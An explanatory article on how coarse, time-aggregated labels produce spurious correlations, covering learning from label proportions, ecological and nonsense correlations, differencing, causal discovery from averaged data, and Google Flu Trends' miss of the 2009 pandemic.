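# Spurious correlations in learning from coarse labels aggregated over time

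## What a coarse, time-aggregated label tells a learner

In supervised learning, a program builds a rule from examples that come with their answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and adjusts the rule until its outputs agree with those answers. Often, though, there is only one figure for a whole group of examples, such as the vote in a district, the number of sales in an hour, or the flu rate of a region in one week. A program can learn from such figures too, sometimes very well. But many different rules reproduce the same figure, and some of them rely on quantities that have nothing to do with the target. Such an association, which holds in the training data but fails once conditions change, is called a spurious correlation.

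Suppose a town's health office records every resident's age, temperature, cough, pharmacy purchases and other details each week. The office wants a rule that predicts from one record whether that person has flu, but it has no individual test results. A laboratory sends it only one number per week, the share of residents who were ill. One person's record for one week is an *instance*, the item the office wants to label. All the records from one week form a *bag*. The laboratory's number is an *aggregate label*, a single label that depends on all the instances in the bag. Researchers call this kind of aggregate label a *label proportion* because it gives the share of instances belonging to one class. *Granularity* refers to the size of the groups or time windows to which labels attach, so weekly figures are coarser than daily ones.

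Privacy is one common reason for using coarse labels. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) describes web advertising, where the click happens on one site and the purchase on another. Safari and Firefox now let advertisers link the two only in aggregate, so a publisher has a list of clicks from some time frame or campaign and the total number of purchases. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) notes that governments publish votes by area and health bodies publish diagnoses by postal district. In other cases, the obstacle is cost. *Learning Time Series Detection Models from Temporally Imprecise Labels* (Adams and Marlin, 2016) aims to improve on smoking studies in which an observer pressed a phone button at every puff, and the times were so inexact that researchers had to line them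 up with the breathing trace by eye. Sometimes the individual label can't be obtained at any price. *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (Tsai and Lin, 2019) gives the example of fertility clinics, which transfer several embryos at once and learn only how many implanted.

### From individual labels to one number

Write $y_i = 1$ if person $i$ is ill and $y_i = 0$ if not. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*, put all such problems in one form: the learner never gets the labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of the $m$ instances in a bag, only

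$$z = g(y_1, \dots, y_m).$$

If $g$ is the mean, $z$ is the share of ill people. If $g$ is the sum, $z$ is a count, which carries the same information as the share when the bag size is known. If $g$ is the maximum, $z$ is 1 if anyone is ill and 0 otherwise; learning from such bags is called multiple-instance learning. The choice of $g$ matters when a recording is cut into time windows. Adams and Marlin note that a label for "any event in this window" discards the number of events, while a count keeps the number but still discards where in the window they fell.

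The health office cannot check its rule person by person, so it checks totals. It applies the rule to every record of a week, averages the outputs and compares the average with the laboratory's share. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, call this proportion matching and describe it as a common way to learn from proportions. With squared errors, training tries to make the following sum small:

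$$\sum_{w} \Big( \frac{1}{m_w} \sum_{i \in w} f(x_i) - p_w \Big)^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the rule's output for record $x_i$, $m_w$ is the number of records in week $w$, and $p_w$ is the reported share. This sum is the *training criterion*. It contains no term for any single person, so two rules with the same weekly averages get the same score, even if their outputs for individuals differ.

### How many answers fit one total

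If the town had only ten residents, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label them ill or well. A reported illness rate of 50% narrows these to the $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ labellings with exactly five people ill. A second week with the same rate also has 252 possible labellings, regardless of who was ill in the first. Four such weeks together have $252^4$ possible labellings, about 4 billion, of which only one is correct.

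The number of labellings that remain possible depends on the label. A share of 10% leaves ten, and a share of zero leaves one. A label that records only whether anyone was ill leaves 1,023 out of 1,024 when the answer is yes. Reporting on smaller groups rules out more labellings. If the laboratory reports separately on two groups of five, with two ill in one group and three in the other, $10 \times 10 = 100$ labellings remain, compared with 252 for a single share of 50%.

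Larger bags make learning harder in bigger problems too. Applebaum and colleagues note that, with the number of instances fixed, larger bags leave less label information. Even when instances are assigned to bags at random, there are simple problems in which no method's excess error can shrink faster than one over the number of bags. Five years of weekly reports give about 260 labels, whether the town has ten residents or a million. Tsai and Lin measured the effect of bag size on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With plain proportion matching, a classifier trained on random bags of 16 images labelled 88.8% of new images correctly, compared with 38.7% for bags of 256.

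The learner has to produce its labelling with a rule, so it cannot choose freely among the 4 billion labellings. Suppose the office considers only rules of the form "ill if the record shows attribute A". With a hundred attributes, these rules produce at most a hundred labellings. If fever marks the ill exactly, the fever rule fits all four weeks. But if five residents also cough each week, and only three of those five have a fever, the cough rule fits all four weeks too, while being wrong about four people in ten. If the office also allows negated attributes, the rule "ill if no fever" fits just as well but is wrong about everybody. Yu and colleagues cite this extreme as a limit of learning from proportions.

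As the list of attributes grows, more irrelevant ones match the labels by chance. If the weekly count of an irrelevant attribute is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, it matches all four weeks once in $11^4 = 14{,}641$ cases. A list of 100,000 irrelevant attributes would then contain about seven that match perfectly.

A problem is *underdetermined* when several different solutions fit its data equally well, which can happen even with a very small family of rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show this with a textbook epidemic model that has just two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a patient stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that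 difference. A transmission rate of 0.8 with two infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten infectious days. Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, fits that agreed on the early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value.

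Epidemiologists get around this by using outside knowledge, such as clinical data on how long patients carry the virus, which narrows the range of $D$, and surveys of who meets whom, which narrow the range of $\beta$. Such knowledge is a *prior*, meaning information or a preference, fixed independently of the labels, that favours some solutions over others. A prior can be as vague as a preference for rules that treat similar records alike. A learner without a prior is still not neutral, because its solution then depends on something arbitrary, such as the starting value above.

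### Two ways to match the totals and be wrong

Inside the bags, the cough rule misclassifies four people, two healthy people as ill and two ill people as healthy, but these errors cancel in the weekly share. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains the difference using false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Accuracy about individuals falls as FP + FN grows, while accuracy about the share falls only as |FP − FN| grows. Here FP + FN is 4 and |FP − FN| is 0.

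The errors also cancel only at a particular share of illness. In the example, 60% of the ill and 40% of the healthy cough, so when half the town is ill, half the town coughs. In a week when nobody was ill, the rule would still count 40% of the town as ill. Weeks with very different shares would therefore have ruled it out, but all four weeks were at 50%. Bags are more informative when their proportions vary, and formal results on learning from known proportions specify when a rule that matches the totals is also accurate for individuals.

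A forecast can also go wrong without classifying individuals. Suppose the office gives up on the records and predicts the weekly share from sales of heating fuel. Fuel sales rise in cold weeks and so, in most winters, does flu. Fuel is an *unrelated indicator*, an input that moves with the aggregate label but has no substantive connection with it. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu rates from web searches, had this problem with search terms that peak in winter. Labels that cover time windows seem especially prone to it. Ma and colleagues object to the assumption, made by many methods, that instances are assigned to bags at random. They argue that real bags rarely form that way, since voters in one region resemble each other and advertisers group users by fixed categories. Weeks aren't random groupings either. Temperature, daylight and school holidays vary from week to week along with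 illness, so a model can use any of them as a proxy for it.

The two failures can occur together, as in the rule "ill if the household bought fuel", but different evidence exposes them. Test results for the ten residents, even from the same winter, would show that the cough rule is wrong. They would not expose the problem with the fuel forecast, because it doesn't predict which people are ill. For that, the office needs a period when cold weather and flu don't coincide, such as a summer outbreak or a freezing January without flu.

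The usual check in machine learning, testing a rule on data set aside before training, provides neither kind of evidence. Here, that data would be some weeks of the same winter. If about half the town is ill in those weeks too, the cough rule gets their shares right, and fuel sales still follow the cold. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a test as a guarantee about average performance on more data of the same kind. It cannot distinguish between rules that tie on that data. They found ties even where every instance had its own label. Using the UK Biobank, a British collection of genetic and health data, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each based on a different selection from nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors scored almost alike on held-out British participants, but their scores varied far more on participants outside that group. The rank correlation between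 the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

Held-out totals still have some value. Tsai and Lin compared the error on held-out bags with the error on individual images, counting each image as a full member of its most probable class. They were surprised to find correlations from 0.67 to 0.99 across three image collections and two ways of forming bags. On those benchmarks, a model that got the totals wrong usually got the images wrong too, so the office could reasonably use held-out weeks to throw out weak rules. It is less clear how widely this holds. When Tsai and Lin averaged the raw probabilities instead, the correlation on one collection was −0.50. In *Evaluating LLP Methods* (LLP stands for learning from label proportions), Franco, Comarela and Crovella (2023) trained 43,200 models on 72 datasets and found that the best way of choosing a model's settings changed with how bags, instances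 and labels depended on one another. Tsai and Lin's test images also came from the same collections as their training images, so their result does not apply to an indicator that works this winter and fails next summer.

### Totals, individuals and actions

Whether it matters that the rule relies on a proxy depends on what the office wants the rule for. Sebastiani names epidemiology, political science and market research as fields that mostly deal in aggregates. An analyst who asks what share of tweets favours a candidate, for example, has little interest in any one tweet. Similarly, fuel sales might be a sensible proxy for a hospital planning next week's beds, because the figures are cheap to collect and available early. As long as new laboratory figures keep arriving, the hospital can see when the forecast starts to drift.

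A rule can predict totals correctly and still be wrong about individuals. A clinic that used the cough rule would treat two healthy people and send two ill ones home in a week when its total was exactly right. Advertisers also need accurate individual predictions, since they bid on one click at a time, and Applebaum and colleagues stress that their aim is to reduce the error on individual labels even though the training data are totals. Yu and colleagues warn that if a rule learned from published proportions recovers individual labels, publishing the proportions may reveal private facts about people.

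Acting on the rule is harder still, because the action can break the association the rule depends on. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in the training photographs, but it will be missing if a clinic runs the classifier before a doctor has examined the patient. For medical uses, they want a model to capture causal relations, which still hold after someone intervenes. Fuel sales have no such relation to flu. If the town rationed heating fuel, the forecast would drop but the number of people with flu would not.

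## Unrelated quantities that correlate once they are averaged

Heating fuel predicts flu in the example town because both rise in winter. Statisticians found associations like this long before machine learning, because much of their data consisted of totals for districts or years. Some of these associations reflected no real relationship. Others were real but looked several times stronger in the totals than among individuals, or had the opposite sign.

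### States instead of people

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often studied crime, voting or birth rates by comparing areas, because they had no figures for individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested this method on the 1930 US census, which recorded race, country of birth and illiteracy for about 97 million people aged ten and over. He computed each correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, first across individuals and then across the percentages for whole areas.

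| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans and under 3% of white Americans were illiterate. The association between race and illiteracy was real but weak for individuals, because most people in both groups could read. It looked almost perfect when averages were compared across the nine divisions. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

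This can happen if immigrants settle where few natives are illiterate. Suppose one district of 1,000 people has 200 immigrants, of whom 20 are illiterate, and 800 natives, of whom 8 are. A second district has 20 immigrants, of whom 2 are illiterate, and 980 natives, of whom 49 are. Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both districts, but the overall illiteracy rate is 2.8% in the district with more immigrants and 5.1% in the other. A district's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not how many people are both. Robinson's argument therefore resembles the counting argument about ten residents and 252 labellings.

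He also gave the exact relation between the coefficients. Let $r$ be the correlation across individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across areas and $r_w$ the average correlation inside the areas. Let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of each variable's variance that lie between areas rather than within them. Then

$$r_e = \frac{r - \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

If the two quantities were uncorrelated among residents of the same area, $r_w$ would be 0 and $r_e$ would be $r/(\eta_X\eta_Y)$. People within a state usually differ far more than state averages do, so the $\eta$'s are small and dividing by them inflates the coefficient. Merging states into larger divisions shrinks the $\eta$'s further. It also raises $r_w$, which lowers $r_e$, but Robinson found this effect considerably weaker, so the divisions gave larger coefficients than the states.

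Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot stand in for correlations between individuals, though they still describe the areas correctly.

### Weeks instead of states

Time windows have the same effect. Suppose daily fuel sales $x_t$ and daily flu cases $y_t$, in suitable units and measured from their own averages, share a seasonal part $S_t$ and have separate daily noise:

$$x_t = S_t + u_t, \qquad y_t = S_t + v_t$$

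The season has variance $s^2$. The noise terms $u_t$ and $v_t$ each have variance $n^2$ and are independent of the season, of each other and across days. The two series share only the season, so their covariance is $s^2$. Each series has variance $s^2+n^2$, so their daily correlation is $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$.

Now average both series over $k$ days. If the season hardly changes within that window, its average still has variance $s^2$. The noise partly cancels, and the average of $k$ independent noise terms has variance $n^2/k$. The correlation between the averages is therefore

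$$\rho_k = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2/k}$$

With $s^2=1$ and $n^2=9$, the correlation is 0.10 for single days, 0.44 for weekly averages and 0.76 for 28-day averages. Robinson's formula, with weeks in place of states, gives the same weekly figure. The two series are uncorrelated within a week, so $r_w=0$, and 22.9% of each series' variance lies between weeks. Dividing the daily correlation of 0.10 by 0.229 gives 0.44.

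The weekly figures also look more convincing in a standard significance test, although they contain less information. For $N$ independent pairs of unrelated values, the correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a year of daily data, the correlation of 0.10 is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual cut-off. When the same data are averaged into 52 weeks, the correlation of 0.44 is 3.2 standard errors from zero.

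The association was already in the daily data, obscured by a lot of noise, before any averaging. Averaging would increase the correlation in the same way if the link were real. If $S_t$ were the number of infected people and $x_t$ a pharmacy's sales of fever medicine, the formula and the numbers would be identical. A high weekly correlation is therefore poor evidence that an indicator has anything to do with flu, because the calculation only requires that the two series share a slowly varying component.

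The formula assumes that the seasonal effect is nearly constant within each window. This is a good approximation for 28 days, where a smooth yearly wave keeps about 98% of its variance. Over a whole year the wave averages out to zero, so the season can't make yearly figures correlate, but changes that take decades still can.

### Church weddings and random walks

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.9512 between the yearly standardised death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. He considered it meaningless, though he imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science. He was dissatisfied with the common explanation that both figures depended on time, because he could not regard time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would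 disappear in a much longer record.

The standard test for ruling out chance was unreliable here because it assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, and these were not. With 46 unrelated pairs, the test gives a standard error of 0.147. The observed correlation was more than six times as large, which should practically never happen by chance if the years are independent. But the marriage share fell for years at a stretch. Only one death rate in the first 23 years was below the average for the whole period, and only five in the last 23 were above it. The 46 years therefore contain far less information than 46 independent observations.

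Yule showed how badly the test can fail by taking two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. But if a cycle takes centuries, a few decades of data cover a stretch so short that each wave is nearly a straight line, and two straight lines correlate at +1 or −1. Yule calculated how often each correlation occurs when the stretch begins at a random point. In every case he calculated, up to stretches of nine-tenths of a cycle, the most common correlations were those farthest from the true value of zero. When he moved the waves closer together, so that their true correlation was +0.5, about one in eight samples covering a fifth of a cycle still gave a correlation below −0.8.

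Fuel and flu correlate because both depend on winter, so their correlation will persist as long as that dependence does. Yule's series, by contrast, could correlate without a common cause because each was smooth enough to drift in one direction over the period his data covered.

Yule also built series by adding up random numbers, so each value was the previous one plus a random step. Such a series is now called a random walk. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, used random walks to measure how often economists might find relationships that do not exist. In each of 100 runs, they generated two independent walks of 50 steps and fitted one as a linear function of the other. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in about three-quarters of the runs. They estimated that keeping the rate at 5% would require a cut-off of 11.2 for the test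 statistic instead of about 2.

In a second set of simulations, the test wrongly found a relationship in 76% of runs with one unrelated random walk as input and in 96% with five. The average share of variance that the fit accounted for, corrected for the number of inputs, rose from 0.26 to 0.59. Longer records also make false alarms more frequent, because the test statistic for independent random walks tends to grow with the square root of the number of observations.

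Random walks can drift arbitrarily far, but unrelated series can appear correlated even when they are less persistent than that. Granger and Newbold considered two unrelated series of 20 values in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one, plus noise. On average, one series would appear to account for 47% of the variance in the other.

A fit may be spurious if each error resembles the one before it. Such errors push the Durbin-Watson statistic towards 0, while independent errors give a value close to 2. The statistic averaged 0.32 in the simulations with one unrelated walk. Granger and Newbold came across an equation that accounted for 99% of the variance but had a statistic of 0.093. They argued that strongly persistent errors mean the equation is wrong, however well it fits. The statistic is useful extra evidence for a learner trained only to reduce its error on totals, because the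 training criterion does not depend on the order of the errors.

### Differencing and removing trend or season

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing, or replacing each value with its change from the previous one. This turns a random walk into a series of independent steps and a steady trend into a constant. After differencing, the test found false relationships between their random walks in 2% to 10% of runs, close to the intended 5%. The range was 7% to 13% for random walks with added noise, because differencing such series leaves neighbouring values correlated.

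They also cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 for the original figures but −0.03 for the yearly changes, where the inputs had no explanatory power. The original fit was therefore weak evidence for a relationship, though sixteen years of changes could easily miss a slow one.

Differencing works worst on coarse data, where the inflated correlations are largest. In the fuel example, if the season is a smooth yearly wave with the same variances as before, differencing the weekly averages cuts the correlation from 0.44 to about 0.006, because the season changes very little in a week and the differences are nearly all noise. Differencing the 28-day averages cuts it only from 0.76 to about 0.26, because the season changes noticeably in four weeks and averaging has already removed most of the noise that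 would hide the change.

Removing the shared slow part would also remove a real correlation if that part were the illness itself. The pharmacy's fever medicine would lose its correlation with flu just as the fuel did. Taking changes can also weaken a real relationship between series that follow a random walk. Suppose $x_t$ is a random walk with steps of variance 1, and $y_t$ equals $x_t$ plus independent noise of variance 9. Over a long record, the correlation between the two series approaches 1. The correlation between their changes is only $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, because the noise enters each change twice.

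Economists call two random walks cointegrated if some combination of them, such as $y_t - x_t$ here, does not drift. Testing for cointegration is better than differencing every series because it can distinguish a lasting link between two series from independent drift. The test is less reliable on aggregated data unless the analyst accounts for the aggregation. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) notes that aggregation can alter the properties these tests examine, along with the distributions used to set their cut-offs.

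Removing a trend usually means fitting a straight line through time and keeping the deviations from it. This would probably remove much of Yule's correlation, since both of his series fell over the period. It works less well on random walks, whose long bends do not follow a line. It also removes the effect of any cause that changes steadily. If death rates had fallen because towns steadily extended their clean water supply, removing the trend would have hidden that effect along with the coincidental correlation with weddings.

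To remove the season, the health office could subtract from each week the average for that calendar week over several years, leaving only departures from a normal year, such as a late epidemic or a mild December. If fuel sales above the seasonal norm do not correlate with flu above the seasonal norm, the forecast relied mostly on the time of year. But the adjustment does not remove weather effects that vary between years. An unusually cold January could still raise fuel sales and keep people indoors, where they infect each other. With five years of data, each weekly norm uses only five values, so one severe epidemic can distort it. And if people catch flu partly because they crowd indoors every winter, the adjustment also removes most of the evidence for that.

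Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would always solve the problem, and suggested fitting models to both the original values and the changes and interpreting the results together. When the results disagree, the analyst needs some idea, from outside the data, of how quickly the supposed cause should act.

### Cause and effect in averaged data

Even without a shared season or trend, averaging can misrepresent a relationship that does exist. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives an example in which aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 causes absence from work at time 10. If someone pools the times into three variables, aspirin is associated with headaches and headaches with absence, but aspirin is not associated with absence. A standard algorithm infers from this pattern that aspirin and absence both influence headaches, even though the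 absence comes after the headache that causes it. *The Granularity Paradox* recounts Tiao and Wei's 1976 proof that averaging can also make one-way influence look mutual. When a cause and its delayed effect fall in the same window, averaging loses their order.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, asked when the original relations can be recovered. They assumed the values at each moment are a linear function of the previous moment's values plus noise, $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + e_t$, where the matrix $A$ holds the strength of each influence. The observer sees only averages over $k$ moments. Fitting the usual models to those averages gives at best $A^k$, which may not determine $A$. With a single variable and $k=2$, an influence of 0.5 and one of −0.5 both give 0.25.

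They proved that enough averaged data determine $A$ if the noise is independent and does not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, $k$ is known, no unmeasured factor drives several variables at once, and some technical conditions hold. With Gaussian noise, different matrices can usually produce the same averaged data. In simulations with $k=2$ and 150 observations, the mean squared error in $A$ was about 0.0002 with non-Gaussian noise and 0.014 with Gaussian noise.

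These conditions are hard for a health office to meet. Winter drives both fuel sales and flu, so the proof does not apply unless the office includes the weather among its variables. The method also becomes harder to use as $k$ grows, and Gong and colleagues recommend a simpler one for $k$ above about 6, which includes going from days to weeks ($k=7$).

The simpler method treats all influences as simultaneous. It cannot estimate how strongly each variable depends on its own past, which distorts its other estimates. In one simulation, the true influence of one variable on another was 0.6, but the method's target value was 2, and its estimate with $k=10$ was 2.03. With $k=2$, where the approximation fails, its estimate was −13.5. On daily averages of temperature and ozone, where temperature is known to affect ozone, it estimated equally strong effects in both directions. The full method, with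 $k$ from 1 to 3, estimated that the effect of temperature on ozone was at least five times as large as the reverse.

Averaging over a large window also removes the non-Gaussianity that identifies the direction of cause, because sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Fan, Gong and Zhang (2024), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data*, measured how quickly this happens in a simulation where one variable was twice another plus non-Gaussian noise. With 10,000 averaged observations, a standard algorithm nearly always found the right direction when $k$ was small, but its success rate fell to 50%, no better than guessing, between $k=3$ and $k=30$.

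Nonlinear relations offer another clue to direction in unaveraged data, but averaging usually makes that clue unreliable too. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $Z$, with no direct link between $X$ and $Z$. Once $Y$ is known, $X$ should add nothing to a prediction of $Z$, and many algorithms rely on this. Now let $Y$ be the square of $X$, and $Z$ the square of $Y$, with $X$ never negative. If $Y$ totals 2 over two days, it may have been 1 on both days, or 0 and then 2. In the first case, $X$ and $Z$ both total 2. In the second, $X$ totals about 1.4 and $Z$ totals 4. The total of $X$ therefore helps to predict the total of $Z$ even when the total of $Y$ is known, and such an algorithm will wrongly infer a direct link.

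Fan and colleagues showed that a single linear relation on either side of $Y$ can prevent this, under conditions that depend on the structure. In their experiments with sums over two moments, a statistical test wrongly detected a remaining dependence between $X$ and $Z$ in 5% of runs when at least one relation was linear, which is the intended error rate, and in 58% when both were nonlinear. No linearity is needed if $X$ and $Z$ are independent causes of $Y$. Their averages remain independent and become dependent once the average of $Y$ is known, as in the original data.

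Later work found a similar limit for averages over cells rather than time. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) derives conditions under which aggregation preserves both the form of causal relations and their patterns of independence. It finds that this is guaranteed only when the relations are linear and the aggregation is also linear, such as a sum or mean.

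Fan and colleagues did get consistently correct results from averaged data in another experiment, where they specified in advance which pairs of variables were directly linked and the algorithm had to infer only the directions. They regard this as a preliminary solution. It requires the user to know already which links are real, and a health office with that knowledge would have left fuel sales out of its forecast.

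## Google Flu Trends: winter search terms fitted to weekly flu rates

In the example town, the health office picked the fuel forecast's single input by hand. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used a program to pick its inputs from 50 million candidate search terms. It estimated the weekly share of visits to American doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already collected this figure from a network of doctors and clinics, but published it with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates lagged by about a day.

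All the visits in one region in one week form a bag, and the CDC's percentage is the bag's label proportion. Google predicted this percentage from what people in the region searched for. It had no records of individual patients and did not try to classify visits.

### From 50 million queries to one equation

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. Each was an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" counted as different queries. For each place and week, they divided the number of searches for each query by the total number of searches and called the result a query fraction.

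The CDC published rates for nine regions, but only during the flu season. Between September 2003 and March 2007 this gave 128 usable weeks, or 1,152 labels across the nine regions. The model linking searches to these labels was

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the share of visits for influenza-like illness, $Q$ is the fraction of searches that concern it, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The function $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds.

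A program tested each query separately to decide which searches belonged in $Q$. In each region, it fitted the equation to 96 of the 128 weeks, predicted the other 32, and computed the correlation between its predictions and the CDC's rates. It did this four times, holding out different weeks each time, so every query had 36 correlations across the nine regions. The program converted each correlation $r$ to $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which spreads out values close to 1, and averaged the 36 results to get the query's score.

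The program then added up the query fractions of the top $N$ queries for different values of $N$. The sum of the top 45 gave the best predictions on held-out data, so Ginsberg and colleagues used that sum as $Q$ in a final fit of the equation to all 1,152 labels.

This last fit estimated only two numbers, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, from more than a thousand labels, so there was little risk of overfitting. The risk was far greater in choosing 45 queries out of 50 million. The program never used the meaning of the words. Ginsberg and colleagues considered removing queries unrelated to flu beforehand, but they worried about losing useful data. They also reasoned that if the best queries were unrelated to flu, they would know the method had failed.

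The final model's correlation with the CDC's rates averaged 0.90 across the regions in the data used to build it. The average rose to 0.97 on 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, that were not used in the selection. But these weeks came mostly from another ordinary winter, so, as with heating fuel, testing on them could not show whether the model relied on the time of year.

### Basketball and the Oscars

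Ginsberg and colleagues sorted the 100 best queries by topic. They judged all of the top 45 to be connected with influenza-like illness, through topics such as remedies, symptoms or complications. They classed 19 of the next 55 as unrelated to flu, and these 19 made up 56% of the search volume of the 55. One of the unrelated topics was high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The query "oscar nominations" ranked 81st, and the model's performance fell steeply once they included it.

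That drop is probably due partly to how the model adds queries together. Each query counts in proportion to its volume, and the Oscar nominations attract many searches in a short period each year. Adding such a query makes $Q$ jump in those weeks regardless of flu rates. Basketball searches last for months, so the error they add could be less visible.

The 45 queries included no obviously unrelated terms, but only because performance on held-out data happened to peak at $N = 45$. The next 55 queries included unrelated terms that scored almost as well as terms about illness. If performance had peaked at $N = 80$, the model would have included some of them.

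Ginsberg and colleagues report that queries about high school basketball ranked too low to enter the model, and they don't describe weeding out seasonal terms. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 critique by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and two colleagues, however, describes Google's developers as weeding out such terms, including those about high school basketball.

### Chance matches and shared winters

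"The Parable of Google Flu" mainly argues, on statistical grounds, that fitting 50 million search terms to 1,152 data points made it quite likely that some terms would match flu without any real link to it. It also concludes that the first version of Google Flu Trends was "part flu detector, part winter detector". These claims need separate tests, because a term can match flu rates by chance or because it follows the same season.

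Suppose every query were pure noise, independent from week to week and region to region. Its correlation with 1,152 labels would have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{1152}$, or 0.03. Because $\beta_1$ can be negative, a query that falls when flu rises is as useful as one that rises with it, so 50 million queries give $10^8$ chances of a high value. The largest of $M$ such values should lie at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ standard errors above zero, which gives

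$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 10^8}{1152}} \approx 0.18$$

The score the program actually used gives the same figure. For noise, each of the 36 converted correlations has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{29}$, or 0.19, and their average has a standard error of 0.031. The best of 50 million averages would be about 0.18. The final model reached 0.90, so chance matches of this kind cannot explain it.

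The 1,152 labels are not independent, however, any more than Yule's 46 years of weddings and deaths were. Flu rates change slowly from week to week, and they rise in all nine regions every winter. As an illustration, suppose that the flu rate and a query each have a correlation of 0.95 between one week and the next. By a standard approximation, 128 weeks are then worth only

$$128 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^2}{1 + 0.95^2} \approx 7$$

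independent weeks. If the nine regions moved separately, they would supply about 59 independent points, and the best accidental match among 50 million queries would be about 0.67. If the regions moved more closely together, the number would be lower. At about 20 points, the best accidental match would reach 0.90. Four winters of flu might well contain no more information than that, so accidental matches are possible after all.

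Chance is still a poor explanation for the list that the program produced. Most of the 50 million queries had nothing to do with illness, so if the matches had been accidental, the best 45 should have looked like a random sample of the pool, with perhaps a few health terms. Instead, all 45 were about health. The unrelated queries that Ginsberg and colleagues name, on basketball and the Oscars, also have an obvious reason to peak in winter.

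A search term that matches flu rates by chance will probably stop matching them in the next season, and held-out data will expose it. But a seasonal term, like fuel sales, stays correlated with flu rates as long as flu follows winter. Ginsberg and colleagues argued that requiring a fit in all nine regions made a chance match much less likely. They were right, but the requirement does little to exclude seasonal terms, because winter comes to all nine regions.

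*The Parable of Google Flu* is therefore right that unrelated terms could fit well, but comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points doesn't explain why, because a list of a few thousand popular queries would also have included winter sports.

### The missed wave of 2009

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread across the United States. Flu rose while winter was ending, which is the kind of test the health office would have wanted for its fuel forecast. The model had not been trained on anything similar. The CDC had provided no rates outside the flu season, so the training criterion included no summer weeks.

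*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, evaluated the model on the 2009 flu pandemic. From late March to early August of that year, the model's correlation with the CDC's rates was only 0.29, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how much illness exceeded the level normal for the time of year. Nationally, the model estimated about 3% of the excess that the CDC's network recorded. In New York City, influenza-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits, while Google's estimate, which covered the whole state, peaked at 1.4%.

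Olson and colleagues also found a high correlation for almost the same months. The model's estimates accounted for 91% of the variance in the national rates, even though the estimates stayed near the level of a normal summer. The two teams used slightly different weeks, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense press coverage, which may explain the gap between their results. Correlation was a poor measure here because it ignores scale. A forecast that rises by a thirtieth of the right amount can still have a correlation close to 1.

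Cook and colleagues' breakdown of the model by search volume shows which searches it relied on. The table also gives the shares for the version that replaced this model in September 2009.

| Type of query | Example | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" (misspelt) | 42% | 6% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
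| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
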